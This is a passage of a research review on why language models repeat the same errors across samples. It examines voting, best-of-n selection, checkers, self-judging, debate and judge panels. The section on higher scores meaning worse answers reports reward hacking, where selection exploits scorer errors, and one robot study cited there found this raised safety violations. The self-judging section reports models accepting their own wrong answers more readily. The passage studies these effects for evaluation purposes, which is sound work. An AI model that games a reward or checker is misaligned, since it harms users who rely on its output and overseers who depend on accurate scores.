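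Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. It was lowest for full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The table shows the GPQA results, where an entry is one person's 50 samples on one question. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the overall accuracy.

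| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong on 52% of all entries and 48% of those with high agreement (95% interval: 40% to 56%), so selecting for high agreement lowered the error rate by only four points. Many of these errors recurred from person to person. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples right.

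This audit is also limited because the students used different prompts, the model versions were not recorded, and the students may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with logged versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, reaching 80% agreement on 81% of questions compared with 63%, although both models had a majority accuracy of 48%. The correlation between agreement and correctness was also lower for GPT-4.1 (0.35) than for GPT-4.1 mini (0.41), but a gap that small could easily be chance on 48 questions.

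A smaller test of Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions. Sonnet was also more accurate overall, by about two questions. The test used ten samples per question with no control over temperature, so it is weak evidence about these particular models.

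### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because models that reason also differ from those that don't in their training data and often in size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the weights. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions answered each of 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, with the same temperature, prompt and grader.

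The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a problem has n wrong answers and n_a of them are the particular answer a, this probability is

Σ n_a(n_a−1) / [n(n−1)].

With five wrong answers of 12, 12, 12, 17 and 20, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the value is 0.3. Althoubi averaged it over all problems with at least two wrong answers:

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
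|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent because both sizes of model attempted the same problems, so it is safer to say only that two models each showed the effect on five benchmarks.

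The two modes did not get the same problems wrong, however. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. The problems still missed with reasoning on might simply be ones with a single tempting mistake, so Althoubi restricted the comparison to problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons then had only seven problems, too few to use. In the other nine, wrong answers still coincided more often with reasoning on, by a median of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 13.3 before the restriction. Only three of the nine differences are individually distinguishable from zero, so the evidence depends on all nine being positive.

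Errors coincide more with reasoning on, but this hardly harms voting because reasoning also makes errors much rarer. A vote is mainly at risk on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. Even if the vote failed on every one of them, it would still fail much less often with reasoning on.

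Althoubi then added two reasoning models and two others, making four of each kind. On problems where some samples were right but fewer than half, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference fits the theory, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance. On MATH-500, a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both groups. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others only because the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with.

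### Meanings and misconceptions learned in training

Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors, but suggested misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. The most direct evidence about a cause comes from Wu and Xiao, who could control whether an error occurred. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some common words had new meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about redefined common words, 25% of those about invented words and 15% of those about words with their usual meanings.

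Giving the model the source's definition raised accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%, correcting 209 errors and introducing six. A definition the model wrote from prior knowledge raised accuracy only to 71%. Most of the errors therefore came from not having the source's definition, and samples probably repeat them because the model uses the word's usual meaning each time. On redefined words, disagreement among ten samples detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

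This can happen in ordinary documents too. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra answered a question about an unlisted name incorrectly when given only the clause, but correctly when also given the definition. Across the real contracts, though, adding definitions corrected only about half of the errors.

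False beliefs that are widespread in training text could have the same effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training corpora contain many factual errors that models can reproduce, although later training reduces some common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Semantic entropy averaged 0.12 for wrong answers and 0.06 for right ones, and its AUROC was only 0.58. This is consistent with models having learned the misconceptions from their training data, but showing that they did would require changing that data.

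When models from different companies repeat the same wrong answer, that also suggests a common source. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on the same 15 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their general preferences among wrong options would alone have led them to match about 31% of the time. Similar training text could explain the overlap, but so could a tempting option or a faulty answer key.

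### Attractive options and option position

A multiple-choice question limits every sample to the same few wrong answers, and one of them may look much more plausible than the others. If wrong answers on GPQA were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two of them would match a third of the time. In Althoubi's runs they matched 61% to 77% of the time, compared with 10% to 26% on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Fixed preferences for particular options also reproduced most of the agreement that Zhang, Tang and colleagues found among wrong answers on GPQA.

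A model may prefer an option for its content or for its position. To separate these, Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, taking 50 samples each time. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. The mini model's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, although the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Repeated samples with the options in a fixed order can therefore agree partly because of an option's position.

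Option position matters less in the tests of newer models. GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer in the original option order and three random ones on 4.4% of Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 5.3%. When only the reasoning instructions changed, the rates were 4.9% and 5.0%, on a slightly different set of questions. Reordering the options exposed few of these errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) used eight option orders to test Jev, a model that returns a decision with a confidence score, and several reproductions of it. Voting across the orders corrected few of Jev's errors. When the reproductions gave the same answer in all eight orders, they were right only 30% to 66% of the time.

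Option position cannot explain the effect of reasoning on Qwen3 either. The weights and the order of the options were the same in both modes, and the effect also appeared on mathematics problems without options.

### Training that concentrates answers

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it on example responses, people's preferences or rewards for correct answers (post-training). Rewards for correct answers can turn an uncertain guess into a repeated answer. Suppose that for some kind of question a model can narrow the answer down to A, which is right 60% of the time, or B, which is right 40% of the time. Pretraining favours giving A with probability 0.6, because that predicts the text best, so the share of samples that agree on A matches A's accuracy. A reward for correct answers favours giving A every time, because this earns 0.6 per question on average,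 while answering A and B in proportion earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. After enough training the samples agree completely, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of collapse onto one answer follows from maximising expected reward itself.

Measurements of models before and after post-training support this account. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question from models with up to 72 billion parameters. When pretrained models answered directly, the level of agreement was close to the accuracy of the common answer, so if about 70% of samples agreed, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Samples from many post-trained models agreed more than their accuracy warranted. In one family built on Mistral-7B,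 the pretrained version and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made calibration much worse.

Agreement can also understate accuracy. When pretrained models reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though far fewer than 100% of the samples gave it.

A model that is right more often will also give more uniform answers, so less variety is not always a fault. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model, through each stage of its training. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning, and most of the loss came while it was learning from the responses of two other models. A version trained by rewards alone kept 93%,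 so rewards were not the main cause of narrowing in this case. On one set of programming tasks, most of the loss of variety came from the removal of incorrect programs.

Switching off Olmo's reasoning did not restore overall diversity, but its final answers on mathematics contradicted one another more often. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as more varied mistakes. This agrees with Althoubi's result for Qwen3.

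Post-training might also explain why self-consistent errors don't decline with model size. All nine models that Tan and colleagues tested were post-trained, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that diversity of meaning declines with size only after post-training. Counting self-consistent errors in the pretrained versions would test this explanation. Developers may also be able to train models so that agreement among samples tracks correctness, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward for doing so.

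### Faulty answer keys

Wrong answer keys can distort ρ and coverage, and they can also make a consistently right answer look like a self-consistent error. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of the 46 GPQA questions. On one of them, the key lists B but every model answered D, which may be a shared mistake or an error in the key.

Wu and Xiao tested their own answer keys by having two models check 20 from each source. Both models supported the key on 18 of the questions with invented vocabulary and 13 of the contract questions, but on only 3 of those about Reddit communities' jargon and 5 of those about a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation. The large effect of supplying definitions comes from the invented vocabularies, where the keys were most reliable. Anyone who counts repeated errors should first check the key on the questions where they occur, especially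 when several models agree on the same alternative.

### What agreement is still good for

Agreement can help decide which answers to check. In Zhang, Gondara and Novikova's financial tests, about 90% of the answers had an agreement score of at least 0.8, and 5.8% of these were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Checking only the low-agreement answers would still miss 60% of all errors. Accepting only the high-agreement answers would lower the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

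Agreement also ranks answers fairly well on some benchmarks. With Qwen3, Althoubi found AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined, with slightly lower values when reasoning was on. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, no way of weighting votes by confidence was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting changed whether the final answer was right in only 1.5% of cases, and 56% of those changes were improvements.

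Agreement can also be used to save computation. In a simulation on Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

Agreement is a poor basis for choosing between models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after allowing for their general medical knowledge. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes with that concept.

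Before relying on unanimous answers in a new field, a user can check some of them against known results, as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend. If 6 of 100 randomly chosen unanimous answers are wrong, the true error rate among such answers is probably between 2% and 13%. Checking unanimous answers to more questions would narrow that range, but sampling the model more times on the same 100 questions would not.

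## Does picking the best of n samples avoid shared errors?

Picking the highest-scoring of n samples avoids a shared error only if at least one sample is free of it and the scorer ranks that sample first. Drawing more samples makes the batch more likely to contain a right answer. It doesn't make the scorer more accurate, and it adds wrong answers that might score highest.

### Between coverage and a vote

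The scorer in best-of-n selection can be a test suite, a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which developers train to predict how good a response is.

If the scorer always rates right answers above wrong ones, best-of-n succeeds whenever the batch contains a right answer, so its accuracy equals coverage. If the score only counts how many samples give the same answer, best-of-n returns the most common answer and does no better than a majority vote. A scorer that reads the solutions can choose a right answer that appears once in a hundred samples, or a wrong one that a vote would never return. Bay and Yearick therefore generalize too broadly when they apply the ceiling on voting to all forms of best-of-n.

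Komiyama and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among five answers from gpt-oss-20b to problems from the 2025 AIME competition. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 91.0% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 85.4% | 62% |
| Language-model judge, tournament | 82.9% | 45% |
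| Language-model judge, whole set | 81.3% | 34% |
| Three reward models | 79.8% to 80.0% | about 25% |
| Random pick | 76.3% | 0% |

The margins of error are between 1.3 and 2.7 points, so the vote's lead over the tournament could be due to chance, but its lead over the reward models is probably real. A score based on the model's own certainty did no better than a random pick. In 5.6% of cases, the five samples included a right answer that the vote didn't pick, so a better scorer could have improved on voting.

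### How often the first accepted answer is right

Many checkers only pass or fail an answer, and the user keeps the first one that passes. Let t be the true-pass rate, the probability that the checker passes a right answer, and f the false-pass rate, the probability that it passes a wrong one. On a task with success rate θ, an attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability θt and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1−θ)f. Otherwise the checker rejects it, and the next attempt has the same probabilities. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

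**P(right | accepted) = θt / [θt + (1−θ)f].**

A checker with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If θ, the chance that a sample is right, is 0.5, the first accepted answer is right with probability 0.475/(0.475 + 0.025), or 95%. If θ = 0.05, the probability is only 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.0475), or 50%, because wrong answers are 19 times as common as right ones but only 1/19 as likely to be accepted. At θ = 0.005 the probability is 9%, and if the model can never solve the task, every accepted answer is wrong.

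The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that this also holds when retries are limited. A higher limit makes the run less likely to end without an accepted answer, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. This matters most in long tasks where each step builds on the last accepted result. By their formula, guaranteeing 95% reliability over 100 steps requires fewer than about one wrong result per 2,000 accepted, assuming later steps can't repair a mistake.

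Across a set of easy and hard tasks, answers accepted on later attempts are more often wrong, even though the formula gives each task the same probability on every attempt. This is because easy tasks tend to pass early, so late acceptances come mostly from hard ones. The next table uses the same checker on a set where half the tasks have θ = 0.5 and half have θ = 0.05.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
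|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer returned | 26% | 48% | 63% | 72.5% |
| Wrong answer returned | 4% | 9% | 18% | 27.5% |
| Nothing accepted | 70% | 43% | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that an answer accepted on the last attempt is right | 88% | 78% | 51% | 50% |

Even with unlimited compute, it can therefore be better to stop early. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer that passes on that attempt would be right with probability above c/(1+c). For c = 4, this threshold is 80%, so the user should stop after two attempts. For c = 8, it is 89%, and even the first attempt is below it.

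### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off the decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

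Weaker models had a higher share of false passes. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried, because even their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also describe Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval with a simple model in which 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The chance that a sampled program is correct, θ, is 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. By the acceptance formula, 96% of accepted programs are correct on easy tasks, but only 37% on hard ones. Unlimited retries would raise accuracy from 56% to 72%, or to 100% with a perfect checker. A program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

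Stroebl and colleagues then tested the effect of false passes on real samples, drawing 200 programs per task from each model. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. False passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

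Their model simplifies by assuming that f is the same for every task. In the data, tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were right. If a language model writes the same bug in most of its samples and the tests miss that bug, f is close to 1 on that task, and passing the tests is almost no evidence that the program is right. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones probably have different rates on these tasks, but the same thing can happen whenever the tests don't catch a model's usual mistake.

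Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar rise on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by roughly how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed one. Human experts judged 28% of the passes false on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. The paper is partly about right answers reached through broken reasoning, so these percentages may include some. Two language-model judges found only about a quarter to a half as many false passes as the experts.

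### When a higher score means a worse answer

When samples are ranked by a numerical score, accuracy may also fall as n grows. Best-of-n picks the sample with the highest score, which may be high because the scorer made an unusual mistake rather than because the answer is unusually good. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an early analysis, examined how optimising against an imperfect reward model can reduce true performance.

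Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. A right answer is usually selected for small n if right answers score higher on average, but for large n the outcome depends on which group produces more extreme scores.

For example, suppose half the samples are right. Scores for right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The average top score in each group is then:

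| Samples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best right answer | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Best wrong answer | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The highest wrong-answer scores match the highest right-answer scores at about 200 samples and exceed them after that. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy falls toward zero as n grows whenever wrong answers have the larger spread, even if right answers have the higher average. If right answers have the larger spread, accuracy approaches 100%, but more slowly than with a perfect checker.

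Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. In this example the formula gives 23, so it is only a rough guide. They also propose a rule for stopping early without knowing which answers are right. It fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. That assumption fails when the scorer generally prefers a model's wrong answer, and the rule would then give no warning.

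Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that for some tasks and scorers, best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold. Their upper bound on the loss from imperfect selection has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. Another grows as √n times the scorer's typical error.

They also tested four reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, using each to choose among 8,192 answers from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single sample. The cautious method, which they call inference-time pessimism, draws an answer at random with weights that favour high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer.

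| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-n lowered accuracy only with the smallest reward model. With the two largest, it was still much more accurate than a single sample even when choosing from thousands, so a large n doesn't always lower accuracy. The cautious method prevented the loss but could not make a poor reward model score answers well.

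More recent robot tests show that exploiting a checker's errors can reduce safety. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a checker predicted the result of each possible action, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted reward. With one kind of error in the checker's predictions, raising n from 30 to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and increased violations from 10% to 18% on a group of human-safety tasks selected because they showed a strong effect. Across all 60 cases, a larger n with a perfect checker raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8%, so the additional candidates helped when the checker could rank them correctly.

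### A model judging its own samples

A model that judges its own answers may share the beliefs that produced the mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models on medical questions about images. Each model judged the same wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

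All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, these ratios imply it would accept between 37% and 68% of its own comparable mistakes. If half the answers are right (θ = 0.5) and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones (t = 0.95), the chance that an accepted answer is right would fall from 83% to between 72% and 58%. A false-pass rate measured on other models' mistakes can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a model checking its own answers.

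A model that finds a wrong answer plausible is more likely both to give it and to approve it, so it may favour its own errors without recognising its own writing. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model leaned towards accepting its own answers, but an answer's plausibility also mattered. When researchers showed it wrong answers it had not produced, it replaced 75% of the hardest to reject, 93% of the easier ones and 99% of the unrelated ones.

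For the same reason, judges may be least reliable on the questions where they are most needed. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova describe a study by Krumdick and colleagues in which experts graded 1,200 responses to business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, language-model judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

Asking the judge several times has the same weakness as sampling several answers. Suppose it approves a right answer 90% of the time and the model's usual wrong answer 80% of the time, and each answer makes up half the samples. Nine independent judgments of each sample would give these results:

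| Rule | Right answer passes | Wrong answer passes | Accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Majority of nine | 99.9% | 98% | 50% |
| All nine approve | 39% | 13% | 74% |

The judge usually approves both right and wrong answers, so a majority vote passes nearly everything. Requiring all nine approvals helps in this example because it magnifies the small difference between the judge's approval rates, 90% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. But it also rejects most right answers, so the model must generate about four answers to get one accepted. If the judge approved wrong answers more often than right ones, this rule would make the accepted answers worse.

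*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trade-off when models checked and revised their own answers. It tested rules of varying strictness, with nine judgments per round. Stricter rules caught more errors but rejected more right answers. Under every rule, the share of right answers the model spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed. Rejecting a right answer does more damage in self-revision than in best-of-n, because the model then changes the answer instead of drawing a fresh sample.

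### When checking does better than voting

Checking can be much easier than generating. As Stroebl and colleagues note, a formal proof that passes a proof checker is guaranteed to be correct, so f is zero and retries are limited only by coverage. Best-of-n also works for programs and long pieces of writing, where a simple vote is impossible because samples rarely match.

Training can make a model a better judge of its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to judge their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and they also got better at judging another model's solutions. The excessive approval seen in other models is therefore not inevitable. Combining several scoring models also reduces exploitation of scoring errors, though *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some exploitation remains.

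A judge's accuracy has to be compared with how often the model is right. If 90% of a model's samples are right, a judge that approves all of them is correct 90% of the time but doesn't help choose among them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) accounts for this by measuring verification only as performance above what always returning the more common verdict would achieve.

Even a mediocre checker can beat a vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. In the discussion of voting, a model answered each of two questions correctly 35% of the time. A large vote got the first question right because the wrong answers were scattered, but it got the second wrong because one wrong answer was more common than the correct one. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (t = 0.8, f = 0.2), the first answer it accepts is right 68% of the time on both questions.

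A vote among only the accepted answers can do better than either method. On the question with the favourite wrong answer, which the model gives 45% of the time, 28% of all samples are right and pass the checker, while 9% give the favourite wrong answer and pass. The right answer now leads, so a large vote will choose it. In general, a vote among accepted answers converges to the right one if

θt > w·f_w

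for every wrong answer, where w is how often the model gives that answer and f_w is how often the checker passes it. On this question, the method works as long as the checker passes the favourite wrong answer less than 62% of the time. A checker can pass few wrong answers on average and still exceed that limit on this one, especially if it is the same model that produced the answer. Developers should therefore measure the false-pass rate on the wrong answers that their model gives most often.

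## What makes attempts less alike?

Raising the temperature or varying the prompt makes a model's answers look more different, but the model mostly keeps failing the same tasks. Combining different models removes some of the shared error, but the combination often does no better than its best member. New information can help much more, because it can raise the success rate θ on tasks where nearly every attempt would otherwise fail.

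### Variety and accuracy

Averaging a model's answers does not remove the error they share, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found with Fermi questions. Suppose a model's estimates centre on ten times the true value. If a higher temperature only spreads them more widely around that centre, the answers disagree more, but the average of many answers is still ten times the true value. A remedy has to move the centre, so the accuracy of the final answer is a better test of a remedy than the amount of disagreement.

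### Temperature

Fortuna and Bertalanič reran four models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, averaging ten answers to each question. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the typical spread among the ten answers grew from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 2.7 (0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude), but the error of their average changed by about 1% at most.

Yes/no judgments gave a similar result. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item three times at a temperature of 0.7. Taking the majority of the three judgments lowered the loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by an average of 0.001. For comparison, majority votes across all the committees in the study had an average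 loss of 0.60.

### Different prompts

In another experiment, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each of five agents its own template for breaking a question into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%. But this was one of six prompt experiments, and the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for all six (p = 0.089). It was also not significant when the team took the median of its answers instead of the average.

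Giving all agents a better prompt may reduce team error more than giving each agent a different one. In the models that used both an original and a revised prompt, the revised one lowered team error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, about twice the improvement from the varied templates. The two experiments used different sets of models, so the comparison is approximate.

Varying the prompt did improve votes among programs, but only slightly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models and five programming languages to write solutions to 224 contest problems. One prompt asked directly for a program, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated votes among three of the rest.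 They compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed:

| What the three programs share or vary | Share of possible gain, all the same | Share of possible gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 27% | 44% |

Programs that share one of these features could still differ in the others. The gain from mixing prompts was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but mixing models helped far more. The benchmark for independence treats all tests of a problem as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall in every row comes from hard tests.

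The same experiment shows why programs that look different can still give little protection against a shared error. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They used only overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. The patterns differed because each version of this shortcut failed on different tests.

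### Debate

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran three rounds of debate between copies of the same model, and disagreement in teams of five fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave exactly the same number by the end on half or more of the questions.

The error that the copies shared on each question changed by less than 1%. A single agent was wrong by an average of 2.28 orders of magnitude, while five agents were wrong by 2.25 before debate and 2.23 after it. The total improvement over a single agent was 2.1% and required generating fifteen times as many answers.

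In a control experiment, each agent revised its answer after seeing only its own previous one. Accuracy improved at least as much as it did with debate, but disagreement nearly doubled. Reading other agents' answers therefore produced the agreement in debate, while debate's small gain in accuracy probably came from the extra revisions. In 22.5% of the debating teams, a software fault showed some agents a misread number, but excluding those teams did not change the result.

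Debate looks better in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested small Llama and Qwen models on three mathematics benchmarks and one of general knowledge. Debate followed by a vote averaged 56.3%, compared with 53.2% for a vote among ordinary samples. It scored higher on all three mathematics benchmarks but slightly lower on general knowledge. One possible reason the results differ from those on Fermi questions is that an agent can spot a mistaken step in a calculation by reading it, while a bad estimate may look as reasonable as a good one.

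Yang and colleagues gained another 3.6 points by replacing the final vote with an auditor, a model that compares the agents' reasoning where it diverges. On grade-school math questions where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time.

### How different are different models?

Errors in Fermi estimates correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, while thirty answers correlated at 0.591 are worth about 1.7. Changing the model reduces the correlation more than changing the temperature does, but much of the error is still common to all the models.

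Different models also make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess over chance comes from the questions rather than from any similarity between the models.

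When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across developers, so choosing two strong models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

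Forecasting errors can be even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two perfectly calibrated forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error even though neither made a mistake.

### Panels of judges

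People often use several models to judge another model's work, hoping that the judges' biases will cancel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 items. In two of the sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

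On the first set, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The figure for nine judges stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 when Kohli changed the data set, the prompt or the temperature. The panel was 8 to 22 points less accurate than independent judges with similar error rates would have been.

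Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time on the first set. All nine judges mislabeled the same 51 items, and they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of them. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for unreliable annotators, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

Li and Hai provide a formula for how far a large panel can improve. In their model, each judge has a hidden score made up of a shared part and an individual part, and its vote depends on whether the score passes a cutoff. If each judge is right with probability p, and r is the correlation between the hidden scores, the error of a very large majority approaches

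Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

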